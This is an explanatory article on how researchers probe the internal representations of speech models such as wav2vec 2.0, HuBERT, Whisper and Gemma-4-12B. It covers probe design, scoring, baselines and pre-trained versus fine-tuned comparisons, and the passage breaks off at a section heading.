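# Interpreting large speech models with probes and comparisons between pre-trained and fine-tuned versions

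## Speech models, fine-tuning and what it means to encode information

A large speech model is a neural network that converts a recording of speech into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Another program, or a further layer of the same network, turns those vectors into a transcript, a speaker's name or a label for the speaker's mood. The values in the vectors result from training, and engineers don't assign them meanings, so researchers have to work out afterwards what information the vectors carry. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, finds that researchers' understanding of this information lags behind the growing number of models.

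Much of the evidence comes from two methods that take little compute. Researchers can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the speech from the model's vectors. Or they can compare a model that has only been through pre-training, its first and largest round of training, with versions that have been fine-tuned, or trained further for a single task. Both kinds of result are easy to misread without some knowledge of how the model computes its vectors.

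### From a waveform to layers of vectors

Many studies use wav2vec 2.0-Base, a model that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020). Its input is 16,000 measurements of sound pressure per second, so a ten-second recording is a row of 160,000 numbers.

Seven convolutional layers shorten the row of measurements. A convolutional layer slides a narrow window along its input and computes a fixed set of numbers, here 512, at each position. The first layer moves its window five positions at a time and the other six move theirs two at a time, so the last layer produces one vector for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 measurements, or every 20 milliseconds. Each of these 20-millisecond steps is called a frame. A frame's vector depends on 400 measurements (25 milliseconds of sound), so neighbouring frames overlap by 5 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech gives about 500 frames.

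A linear map then expands each vector from 512 numbers to 768, and 12 transformer layers process the result in sequence. Each layer recomputes every frame's vector by mixing in information from the other frames, in proportions it calculates from the vectors, and leaves the number of frames unchanged. For this recording, the 12 layers produce 12 sets of about 500 vectors, or roughly 4.6 million numbers. These vectors are the model's representations, and "layer 7" in a probing study usually means the output of the seventh transformer layer. The whole model has 95 million adjustable weights, which is small by current standards.

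*Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes localized representations, which depend on a short stretch of sound, from contextualized ones, which can depend on the entire recording. The convolutional vectors are localized, and the transformer vectors are contextualized. Because the transformer mixes information between frames, a probe that identifies a word from a single frame at layer 8 may be using information from outside that frame's 20 milliseconds.

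### Contrastive, predictive and supervised training

wav2vec 2.0 learns from recordings without transcripts. During pre-training the procedure hides about 49% of the frames, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, and replaces each hidden frame's vector with one shared placeholder. A separate component converts the original convolutional vectors into units from a finite stock: it picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. At every hidden frame, the transformer's output has to lie closer to the true unit than to 100 distractors, which come from other hidden frames of the same recording. The loss for one frame is

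L = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃)/κ) ]

where c is the transformer's output, q is the true unit, sim is cosine similarity and κ is a constant (0.1). The sum runs over all 101 candidates. A further term in the loss encourages the model to use all the entries in the lists. Since the distractors share a speaker and a microphone with the true unit, recognising the voice should help little with this task. Whatever changes from moment to moment within a recording should help more, and much of that is the speech sounds.

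HuBERT keeps almost the same architecture but predicts labels instead of solving a contrastive task. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) obtained the labels through two rounds of clustering. For the first round, they described each frame by 39 numbers that summarise the shape of its sound spectrum and how that shape is changing (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs). They grouped the frames into 100 clusters and trained a model to predict the cluster numbers of hidden frames. For the second round, they grouped the vectors from layer 6 of that model into 500 clusters and trained a new model on the new cluster numbers. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* that the second model starts from random weights. Only its targets therefore come from the first model, which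 makes the two rounds a useful natural experiment.

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. Whisper's input is a 30-second spectrogram, a table of the energy in 80 frequency bands over time. An encoder turns the spectrogram into one vector per 20 milliseconds, and a decoder writes the text token by token. Probing studies often use only the encoder, because its vectors line up with the audio in the same way as wav2vec 2.0's. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) pairs Whisper-small with wav2vec 2.0-Base because both have 12 encoder layers of 768 dimensions. However, Whisper was trained on 680,000 transcribed hours and wav2vec 2.0-Base on 960 untranscribed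 ones, so a difference between the two models could come from the objective or from the data.

Language models that accept audio put one of these encoders in front of a text model. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design as an audio encoder, an adapter and a large language model. The adapter reshapes the encoder's vectors so the language model can process them alongside the vectors for written words. Qwen2-Audio, for example, joins the Whisper large-v3 encoder to a language model with about 7 billion weights, according to *Hearing to Translate* (2025). Such a system has two stacks of layers to examine, and the language model can fail to use information that the encoder preserved.

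### Fine-tuning and word error rate

After pre-training, wav2vec 2.0 produces vectors but cannot produce text. To make a speech recogniser, Baevski and colleagues added a randomly initialised output layer on top of the transformer and trained the model on transcribed speech. They updated only the output layer for the first 10,000 steps, then updated the transformer as well. The convolutional layers stayed frozen throughout, so with this method any difference between the pre-trained and fine-tuned representations arises above them.

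A transcript does not indicate which letter belongs to which frame, and there are far more frames than letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the standard loss for this situation, gets round the problem by adding a blank symbol to the alphabet. The output layer gives every symbol a probability at every frame. A string of one symbol per frame becomes text by a fixed rule: merge repeated symbols, then delete the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both become "cat", and a blank between two l's preserves the double letter in "hello". The loss is

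L = −log Σ Π p(symbol at frame t)

where the product runs over the frames and the sum over every string that reduces to the correct transcript. Training raises the combined probability of all those strings without favouring any one alignment.

Speech recognisers are usually scored by word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "please call the front desk before noon today" and the system prints "please call front desk before new on today", it has dropped "the", replaced "noon" with "new" and added "on". That is three errors in eight words, a WER of 37.5%. WER also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors, and Radford and colleagues saw it fall by up to half on some datasets once they standardised the text. After fine-tuning on ten minutes of transcribed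 speech, the larger version of wav2vec 2.0 reached a WER of 4.8% on the easier test recordings of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobooks. It did so with a separate language model to help choose words.

Researchers can add other output layers to the same pre-trained model. Wang, Boumadane and Heba (2021), in *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition, Speaker Verification*, fine-tuned both models to recognise emotion, to check whether a voice belongs to a given person and to extract a speaker's intent. Their best emotion classifier reached 73% accuracy on speakers absent from its training data. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compared wav2vec 2.0-Base with versions fine-tuned for speech recognition and for speaker identification. This comparison is informative because, as Mohamed and colleagues note, a speech recogniser should keep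 the content and ignore the speaker, while a speaker identifier should do the reverse.

### Phones, prosody and the recordings that supply labels

A probe needs labelled examples, and most labels in this field concern phones, prosody or speakers. A phone is a single speech sound, such as the first sound of "sip". A phoneme is a category of sounds that speakers of a language treat as equivalent. English speakers treat the p in "pin" and the p in "spin" as one phoneme, although only the first is pronounced with a puff of air. Many papers use the two words interchangeably.

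Prosody covers the pitch, timing and loudness of speech. Stress separates the noun "record" from the verb, and tone separates Mandarin words that share the same consonants and vowels. Intonation can turn a statement into a question with the same wording, and *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tests audio language models on such statement-question pairs. Tanibata and colleagues use probes to predict both the pitch in hertz and whether it lies above or below the speaker's own median. A deep voice at the top of its range is low in hertz but above its median, so "the model encodes pitch" could refer to either measure. Speaker identity, unlike phones and pitch, stays constant across a recording, so every frame has the same label.

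Phone labels also need start and end times. The TIMIT corpus has hand-marked times for every phone in about five hours of read American English, from 630 speakers in eight dialect regions. Researchers normally merge its 61 phone symbols into 39 classes for scoring. LibriSpeech is far larger, with 960 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers, but its transcripts have no phone timings. Researchers get these through forced alignment, in which software uses a recording and its transcript to estimate where each word and phone begins and ends. A phone of 80 milliseconds covers about four frames, so an alignment error of 20 milliseconds is enough to give a frame the wrong label. Shen and colleagues label individual frames, whereas de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, average the frames inside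 each phone, syllable or word.

Both corpora consist of read speech, so results from them may not hold for conversation or noisy rooms. LibriSpeech also supplied the pre-training audio for wav2vec 2.0-Base and HuBERT-Base, so a probe trained on its training recordings measures representations of audio that these models have already processed many times.

### Three meanings of "the layer encodes X"

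A paper's report that a layer encodes stress or speaker identity may mean any of three things. Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that authors often refer to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining the terms.

When a paper says that a layer encodes X, the weakest claim it could be making is that X is decodable, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict X from the layer's vectors better than a stated baseline. A stronger claim, about share, is that X accounts for much of the variation in the vectors. Most readers probably have in mind a claim about use, that the model's output depends on the information about X in that layer.

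A probe can detect a property perfectly even when that property explains little of the variance in a model's vectors and doesn't affect its output. As a made-up example, suppose half the speakers in a dataset come from one region, and one of the 768 numbers in each vector is +1 for them and −1 for everyone else. The other 767 numbers each have the same variance but are unrelated to region. A probe can then identify region without error, but region accounts for 1/768 of the total variance, or about 0.13%. If every later weight that multiplies this number is zero, the number has no effect on the model's output.

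Real models show milder versions of the same gap. In wav2vec 2.0-Base, Shen and colleagues could decode the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the phone with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These figures don't show which property accounts for more of the vectors, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. To measure this, they predicted the vectors from known properties of the speech, leaving out one group of properties at a time. Phones contributed more than speaker identity. In the top layers of the version fine-tuned for speaker identification, a probe could still decode phones, although phone information added almost nothing to predicting the vectors.

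Neither measurement shows whether the model uses the information. A probe may succeed by relying on a correlated cue that the model ignores, so *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) treats its probe scores only as measures of "linear accessibility". Peng and Nuchged, for example, tested four audio language models on recordings with matched wording and contrasting prosody, in 11 combinations of model and contrast. In eight combinations, the correct category was readable inside the language model. Yet in seven of the 11, the audio improved the answers less than a written note stating the prosody did. The finding is firmer for emotion than for questions and statements, where the internal signal held less than half of the one bit needed to separate the two classes.

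To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is not enough by itself, because it shows only how the measured quantity changed. If that quantity was a probe score, the comparison shows a change in how well the probe can decode the information.

### Why the usual test subjects date from 2020 and 2021

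In 2026, Shen and colleagues called their test models "classic", and wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are still standard choices. Their weights and code are public, so anyone can extract the activations, and fine-tuned versions already exist for many tasks. Researchers can also repeat the pre-training. Tanibata and colleagues retrained both Base models on two graphics processors, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues trained six models on Dutch, each taking about 16 to 100 hours on 16 processors. Because these models are familiar, researchers can check a new method against known results.

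*Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) covers 24 models with 39 million to 3.3 billion weights. Seventeen are transformers and seven are Conformers, which add convolutions to the transformer design. The paper attributes this imbalance to which models are publicly available.

How well earlier findings apply to newer systems depends on how those systems were built. DeSTA2.5-Audio, one of the models that Peng and Nuchged tested, contains an unmodified Whisper encoder, so findings about that encoder apply to it directly. Qwen2-Audio's developers retrained its Whisper encoder, so older findings about Whisper may not hold there. Phi-4-multimodal uses a Conformer encoder. On one emotion corpus with matched wording, its probe scores were lower than those of an untrained network, while probes on the Whisper-based models reached about 72% accuracy on the same clips.

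Less is known about what happens once the vectors enter the language model. In *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, Chen, Huang and Lee (2026) say that speech-only models are well documented but that the internal workings of audio language models have rarely been examined. Researchers have begun to study larger open systems, including Qwen3-Omni-30B and its 48-layer text model in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026). Outside researchers can score the answers of commercial voice assistants, but they can't probe the models when the owners release neither weights nor activations.

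## How probing classifiers are built and scored

Most probing studies of speech still follow the procedure in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Belinkov and Glass, 2017). Belinkov and Glass froze the weights of DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser with two convolutional and seven recurrent layers, and ran TIMIT recordings through it. They trained a small classifier on each layer's output to identify the phone at each frame, then scored the layer by the classifier's accuracy on held-out recordings. The fifth recurrent layer scored highest, at 33.67% on 60 phones, compared with 7.25% for always guessing the most common phone. Accuracy fell in the layers above the fifth.

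### The steps

A researcher first chooses a property and finds recordings with labels for it. The labels then have to match the model's frames. *Probing exercise* (Pouw, 2025), from a tutorial for the Interspeech 2025 conference, predicts the positions of a speaker's tongue, lips and jaw, which sensors measured 100 times per second. wav2vec 2.0 produces 50 vectors per second, so Pouw halves the rate of the sensor data and trims any extra frames at the end. When the labels are phones, some frames straddle the boundary between two phones, and researchers often assign each of these frames to the phone that fills more of it.

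The researcher runs each recording through the model once and saves the activations. The model's weights stay fixed, because training them on the labels would change the representations under study. The researcher can keep every frame as a separate example or average the frames of a phone, word or recording into one vector.

The simplest probe for a property with several classes is a linear softmax classifier:

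p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector from the model, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b has one number per class. Wh + b gives each class a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With 768-dimensional vectors and 39 phones, W has 768 × 39 = 29,952 weights and b has 39, so the probe has 29,991 parameters, about one for every 3,000 in wav2vec 2.0-Base. For a numerical property such as pitch, researchers leave out the softmax and usually minimise the squared error.

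The researcher then scores the probe on recordings not used in training, preferably from new speakers, and repeats the process with a new probe for every layer. Pouw trains 156 probes, one for each combination of 13 representations (the transformer's input and its 12 layers), six sensors and two directions of movement. For the front-to-back position of the tongue blade, the correlation between predicted and true positions rises from 0.65 at the transformer's input to 0.81 at layer 10, then drops to 0.46 at layer 11. The ten test sentences came from the same speaker as the 50 training sentences, so these results may not hold for other people.

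### Reading the score

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how frequent the most common class is. Suppose the most common phone accounts for 10% of frames and a probe classifies 70% of frames correctly. Always guessing that phone gives an error of 90%, and the probe cuts this to 30%, a relative reduction of (90 − 30)/90, or two thirds. If the most common phone accounted for 60% of frames, the same 70% accuracy would cut the error from 40% to 30%, a relative reduction of only a quarter. The same calculation works with stricter baselines, such as a probe on an untrained model.

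Accuracy also favours common classes. Many studies therefore report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which gives a rare phone as much weight as a common one. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of frames the probe labels "s" that really are s) and recall (the share of true s frames it finds). A baseline that always guesses the most common of 57 phones scores zero on the other 56, so its macro-F1 is close to zero.

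The usual score for regression is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than predicting the mean scores below zero. Pouw's correlation is less strict because it ignores errors of scale, so it could still be perfect if every predicted movement were twice its true size.

### Choices that move a layer's score

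A score depends on the probe and the data as well as on the layer, as *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* cautions. In an early comparison, *Probing Acoustic Representations for Phonetic Properties*, Ma, Ryant and Liberman (2020) classified phones using features from four pre-trained models and two conventional descriptions of sound. They used TIMIT and five versions of it recorded through other equipment. With logistic regression, a linear probe, filter-bank features (the energy in 40 frequency bands) scored a macro-F1 of 38.3 out of 100, and the best pre-trained model, DeCoAR, scored 67.1. A small neural network raised the filter banks to 46.1 but DeCoAR only to 67.2, so DeCoAR's lead shrank from 29 points to 21. With another linear classifier, trained with a different loss, the lead was 47 points, so even two linear probes can give quite different results for the same features.

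*Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023) found that changing the probe also severely altered the ranking of models on every task except speech recognition on LibriSpeech. A follow-up with a nearly identical title, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), recommends larger probes in various scenarios. It is meant to help engineers choose a model, though, and they will often put a large network on top of the representation anyway.

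In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise using the simplest probe that works when the goal is interpretation. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the layer may hold the property in a complicated form, or the probe may be computing the property from other cues. They also suggest description-length probes, which score accuracy and complexity together, so a property counts as more strongly encoded when a simpler probe can extract it. However, Belinkov and Glass found similar trends across layers with linear and nonlinear probes, so the trend may depend less on the type of probe than the accuracy at each layer does.

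Wider vectors also have an advantage because they give the probe more parameters. Ma and colleagues reduced all their features to 400 dimensions to remove this advantage.

Using several frames instead of one usually raises the score. In DeepSpeech2, a window of neighbouring frames added 10 to 15 percentage points to phone accuracy. Averaging frames, however, can blur them together. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compared the middle frame of each phone with the average over the phone. They tested whether the vector for b, minus the vector for d, plus the vector for t, is close to the vector for p. The middle frame did about as well as the average and often better. For a constant property, such as the speaker's identity, averaging over a whole recording should help because it evens out the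 differences between phones.

A lower frame rate can by itself reduce a probe's accuracy from one layer to the next. Each convolutional layer in DeepSpeech2 halves the number of frames, which left the probes with about 988,000 training frames at the input and 234,000 after the second convolution, where phone accuracy dropped sharply. When Belinkov and Glass ran the same trained convolutions without skipping frames, accuracy dropped less, so part of the original drop came from coarser timing and fewer training examples.

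Pitch and loudness are continuous, and researchers can train a probe to predict either the value itself or a class such as low, normal or high. Classes make it easier to compare results across properties. However, a probe may separate three broad classes so accurately from an early layer that its scores on later layers can't show whether finer differences become easier to extract.

How the data is split into training and test sets can matter more than any of these choices. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained an emotion classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0-Base vectors. On the RAVDESS corpus, which has 24 speakers, its accuracy fell from 84.7% when the same actors appeared in the training and test data to 70.8% when the test actors were new. On SAVEE, which has four speakers, it fell from 84.4% to 58.8%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute such losses to memorised voices, although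 the small number of training voices probably contributes on SAVEE. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) controlled for the amount of data and still found that classifiers detected depression much less accurately in unseen speakers.

A bad train-test split can also lower a probe's score. In a text-model study, *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split often put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe at layer 8 then scored 24.4%, below chance. It scored 56% when pairs stayed together. Speech data has a similar problem because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a random split of frames puts many neighbours in different sets.

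New recording conditions are an even harder test. When Ma and colleagues trained a DeCoAR probe on clean TIMIT and tested it on a version sent over mobile phones in a moving van, macro-F1 was below 30, compared with more than 70 on clean speech.

### Why a rising curve doesn't mean more information

If a phone probe does better at layer 8 than at layer 1, it is tempting to conclude that layer 8 contains more information about phones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a basic objection to this. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information:

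I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that, for any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Each layer of a speech model computes its vectors from those of the layer below, which can lose information about the label but can't add any. Taken together, the vectors at layer 8 therefore can't contain more information about the phones than the vectors at layer 1 or the waveform. Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT, a text model, doesn't lose information either, because it almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so the sentence can in principle be recovered. When a probe that uses a layer's vectors for the whole input scores higher at a later layer, the information has become easier for that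 probe to extract.

Pimentel and colleagues used the same framework to reject the preference for simple probes. On average, a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information. With 39 equally common phones, for example, H(T) is log₂ 39, or about 5.29 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits would show that the representation holds at least 3.79 bits of information about the phone. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best-performing probe, whatever its size.

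Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They predicted parts of speech in 11 languages, training 50 networks for each estimate. fastText gives a word the same vector in every sentence, yet BERT's vectors beat it in only five languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which the theorem rules out for perfect probes. The probes had too little data to extract all the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not offer one.

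*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure of only the information that a limited family of predictors can use. For example, an encrypted message contains its sender's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message makes that information usable to them without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise notes that a transformation can make existing information more usable without violating the data-processing inequality. If the family is the set of linear classifiers, a linear probe estimates how much information they can use.

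The strongest available probe is the right one for testing whether a layer has lost a property altogether. To compare how accessible the property is across layers, a researcher has to use the same type of probe on every layer and state which type it is. A perfect probe given each layer's representation of the whole input could never score higher at a later layer, even if the property had become more accessible.

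### What one frame gains from its neighbours

The data-processing inequality applies to all the frames together. A single frame's vector can gain information about the label T, because a transformer layer also uses the other frames to compute it. This gain is at most I(T; X | x), the information that the whole recording X adds about the label when the frame's own sound x is known. Pimentel and colleagues derive the same quantity for a word and its sentence.

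Predicting words from single frames tests whether a frame's vector includes context, since 25 milliseconds of the vowel in "cat" can't reveal the whole word. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained linear probes on single frames to pick the correct word out of 8,217. The probes had little success on the last convolutional layer, where each frame depends only on its own stretch of sound. Accuracy peaked at a little over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Huo and Dunbar then subtracted the part of each vector that a regression could predict from the current phone and its two neighbours. Accuracy on words of three to six phones fell substantially in those layers but stayed well above what the three phones alone would allow. They used five-fold cross-validation on frames and don't mention keeping each recording within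 one fold. If frames from one spoken word were in both the training and test sets, 90% is too high an estimate for new recordings, but the contrast with the convolutional layer would still show that the later layers add context to each frame.

In the same study, phone accuracy rose from 46% at HuBERT's last convolutional layer to 87% at the top. In wav2vec 2.0, it rose from 51% to 85% at layer 9, then fell to 74% in the last two layers. The most common phone made up 11.6% of frames. These accuracies don't show how much of the rise comes from easier extraction and how much from context. Choi and colleagues' results suggest that context contributes, at least in some models. In the upper layers of WavLM-Large, a relative of HuBERT, the middle frame of a phone also carries features of the phones immediately before and after it, such as voicing. The features of the three phones lie along nearly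 perpendicular directions, which would let a linear probe tell them apart.

### Gemma-4-12B, a language model without an audio encoder

Unlike most audio language models, Google's Gemma-4-12B has no separate audio encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames of 640 samples, and one linear map turns each frame into a vector of 3,840 numbers. The language model's 48 layers do all further processing. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) probes 49 representations, which are the output of the linear map, counted as layer 0, and the output of each of the 48 layers.

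The probes were trained and tested on the 4,620 recordings in TIMIT's training portion. The model received no text prompt, because a prompt could have influenced the audio vectors. Every layer's probe had the same examples, the same five folds and the same starting weights. No speaker appeared in both the training and test parts of a fold, except when the task was to identify the speaker. Each layer also had control probes trained on shuffled labels.

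| Property | Score | Baseline | Peak | Layers within 5% of the peak | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (log scale, voiced frames) | R² | 0.00 | 0.93 (layer 4) | 3–4 | 0.24 |
| Loudness (log energy) | R² | 0.00 | 0.94 (layer 5) | 2–7 | 0.03 |
| Speaker, whole recording | accuracy | 0.2% | 99.7% (layer 6) | 3–8 | 0.4% |
| Voiced or unvoiced | macro-F1 | 0.35 | 0.87 (layer 7) | 2–13 | 0.62 |
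| Phone, 57 classes | macro-F1 | 0.003 | 0.646 (layer 11) | 8–11 | 0.08 |

The pitch result illustrates how information can become easier to extract in later layers. At layer 0 the probe's R² was −0.02, although 40 milliseconds of a voice at 100 hertz contain four complete cycles. A linear probe can't use them because reversing the sign of every sample leaves the pitch unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of the samples. At layer 4, R² was 0.93. Context from other frames may have helped, since pitch changes slowly, but much of the information was already in the frame at layer 0.

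Phone macro-F1 was only 0.04 at layer 0. Because many phones are short, Rahul and colleagues worried that 40-millisecond frames would blur the labels. In about 31% of non-silent frames, no phone filled 80% of the frame. Including those frames barely changed the score (0.649 against 0.646), though most frames were the same in both tests. Another probe at layer 11 separated phone changes at the start of a word from those inside a word, with a macro-F1 of 0.85 against a baseline of 0.43. This probe might have relied on stress or on which sounds tend to begin English words.

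Rahul and colleagues treat the order of the peaks as approximate, because the highest of 49 scores depends partly on chance and several of the near-peak ranges overlap. The drops after the peaks are much larger than this uncertainty. By layer 24, speaker accuracy had fallen to 1.6% and phone macro-F1 to 0.13. Linear probes can extract little at that layer, but a nonlinear probe might extract more. The speaker score was measured on speakers in the probe's training data, and all the recordings are clean, read English.

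### Speaker attributes in 11 models

Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, covered more models with less detailed labels. They probed 11 versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM, with 12 to 48 transformer layers. They averaged the frames of each recording and trained probes with one hidden layer of 500 units on 212,400 recordings. The probes predicted speaker, gender and emotion, as well as pitch, tempo and energy, each divided into three classes.

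Pitch was easiest to decode at the convolutional output or the first transformer layer in all 11 models, with peak accuracies of 93.5% to 96%. Tempo accuracy peaked much later, at the last layer in three of the five larger models, which fits tempo's close link to the words being spoken. Speaker accuracy was generally highest in the early layers and then declined, but in some of the larger models it recovered near the final layers, contrary to the common view that these layers suppress speaker information. Chiu and colleagues also probed five networks built to recognise speakers. These identified the speaker in at least 98% of test recordings but reached 67.5% to 71.5% on tempo, compared with 84.5% to 89.5% for the general models.

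Small differences between the models are unreliable because the test set has only 200 recordings, so an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On the test set, wav2vec 2.0-Base was the best of the six smaller models at identifying speakers, with 87.0% accuracy against 83.5% for WavLM-Base-Plus. On 23,603 validation recordings, with probes on the same layers, WavLM-Base-Plus scored higher, with 83.6% against 81.6%. The gap between smaller and larger models is more reliable. Validation accuracy for identifying speakers was 72% to 84% in the smaller models and 95% to 99% in the larger ones, although the larger models' wider vectors also gave their probes more parameters.

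The gender and emotion scores call for more caution. The same 200 recordings were used to test speaker identification, so their speakers must also occur in the training data, and a gender probe could do well by recognising familiar voices. For emotion, about 84% of the corpus comes from collections labelled entirely "Neutral". If the test set has the same mix, always answering "Neutral" would score at least 84%. HuBERT-Base's 90% would then cut the error rate of that baseline by little more than a third, and WavLM-Large's 95% by about two thirds. Most of the recordings with other emotions come from separate collections, so a probe could also gain accuracy by detecting differences in recording conditions.

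## Baselines that show what a probe score is worth

A majority baseline always gives the most common label, such as "Neutral" in an emotion test, and ignores the recording. A probe that beats it has found something useful in the vectors. However, the property might already be easy to read from the sound, the network's architecture might make it readable without any training, or the probe might have learned a shortcut. Stricter baselines test these explanations one at a time.

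### Majority guesses and raw sound

Speech probes rarely fail to beat the majority-guess baseline. When Shen and colleagues decoded speakers and phones from three versions of wav2vec 2.0-Base, the probes beat it at every layer of every version, including the later layers of the speech recogniser, where speaker accuracy had declined. Beating this baseline therefore doesn't show whether a layer makes the speaker easy to identify or has lost most of that information.

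A majority guess is harder to beat when it can use partial information. Huo and Dunbar compared their word probe with two such guesses. Guessing the most common word for a given run of three phones was correct 50.3% of the time. Guessing from the word's length was correct for 14.9% of three-phone words and 0.4% of four-phone words. The probe beat both guesses in its best layers.

The next baseline gives the same probe raw acoustic features, such as mel filter banks or MFCCs, to test whether the property was already easy to read from the sound. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, filter banks alone reached more than half of DeCoAR's phone score. However, a model might beat this baseline because of its width or its access to context. A filter-bank frame has 40 or 80 numbers and covers a few hundredths of a second, while a transformer's vector has 768 or more and can draw on the whole recording.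 Giving the probe a window of neighbouring filter-bank frames reduces the difference, but an untrained copy of the model matches both width and context exactly.

### Phones in untrained networks

A randomly initialised model has the same layers as the trained one, but its weights are random. If a probe does equally well on both, training hasn't made the property easier for that probe to extract.

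Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, made this comparison for phones. They noted that earlier phone-probing studies, including Belinkov and Glass's work on DeepSpeech2, hadn't reported it. The first of their three models was a speech recogniser with 12 transformer layers, trained on LibriSpeech. The second learned to match photographs with spoken captions. It had four recurrent layers, which process frames in order and carry information from each frame to the next. The third had a very similar recurrent encoder but learned to transcribe the captions. Its WER was high, at 24.4%, because they designed it to resemble the second model.

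They applied two methods to each layer. One was a linear probe. The other was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tests whether items with similar phones also have similar vectors. They used both methods on single frames and on whole recordings. For a single frame, the probe predicted the phone, and RSA counted two frames as similar if they had the same phone. For a whole recording, they pooled all the vectors into one, and the probe predicted which phones occurred anywhere in the recording. RSA compared the recordings' phone sequences by

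similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer sequence

"Cat" and "cap", for instance, differ in one phone out of three, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

For the transformer, every method except single-frame RSA showed a clear gap between the trained and untrained versions, and phones were most decodable shortly before the last layer. For the recurrent models, the single-frame probe gave the trained and untrained versions similar scores at every layer, but the whole-recording scores differed from the first recurrent layer onwards. In the captioning model, the phone result also held after a control for similarity between the pictures. Single-frame RSA gave low correlations throughout, possibly because few pairs of frames share a phone, which limits how strong the correlation can be.

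Chrupała and colleagues attribute the high scores of the untrained recurrent networks to the way the layers connect. A recurrent layer computes its vector at time t from the layer below at time t and from its own vector at time t − 1. Even with random weights, it recombines the features of the sound and combines them with information from the recent past, and the next layer does the same. Both effects can help a linear probe, so phones become easier to decode with depth. Reservoir computing uses the same effects by passing a signal through a fixed random network and training only a simple model on its output.

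An untrained transformer has no built-in link from each frame to the one before it. From the first layer on, each vector mixes information from all the frames in random proportions, so the vectors are close to random and further layers don't help. This would explain the transformer's flat curve. For whole recordings, averaging an untrained recurrent network's vectors over time brings them close to zero, which leaves the probe little information to use. These explanations are plausible, but Chrupała and colleagues didn't test them by altering the connections.

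They recommend always running the analysis on an untrained model and using more than one method. If they had used only the single-frame probe, they would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phones. They also suggest adding whole-recording measures to single-frame ones, preferably with a plain average, because learned pooling weights gave more erratic results. This last recommendation rests partly on their view that a good method clearly separates trained from untrained models. That view is reasonable for phones in a speech recogniser, but a good method should find no gap for a property that training doesn't affect.

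### Speaker scores below the untrained baseline

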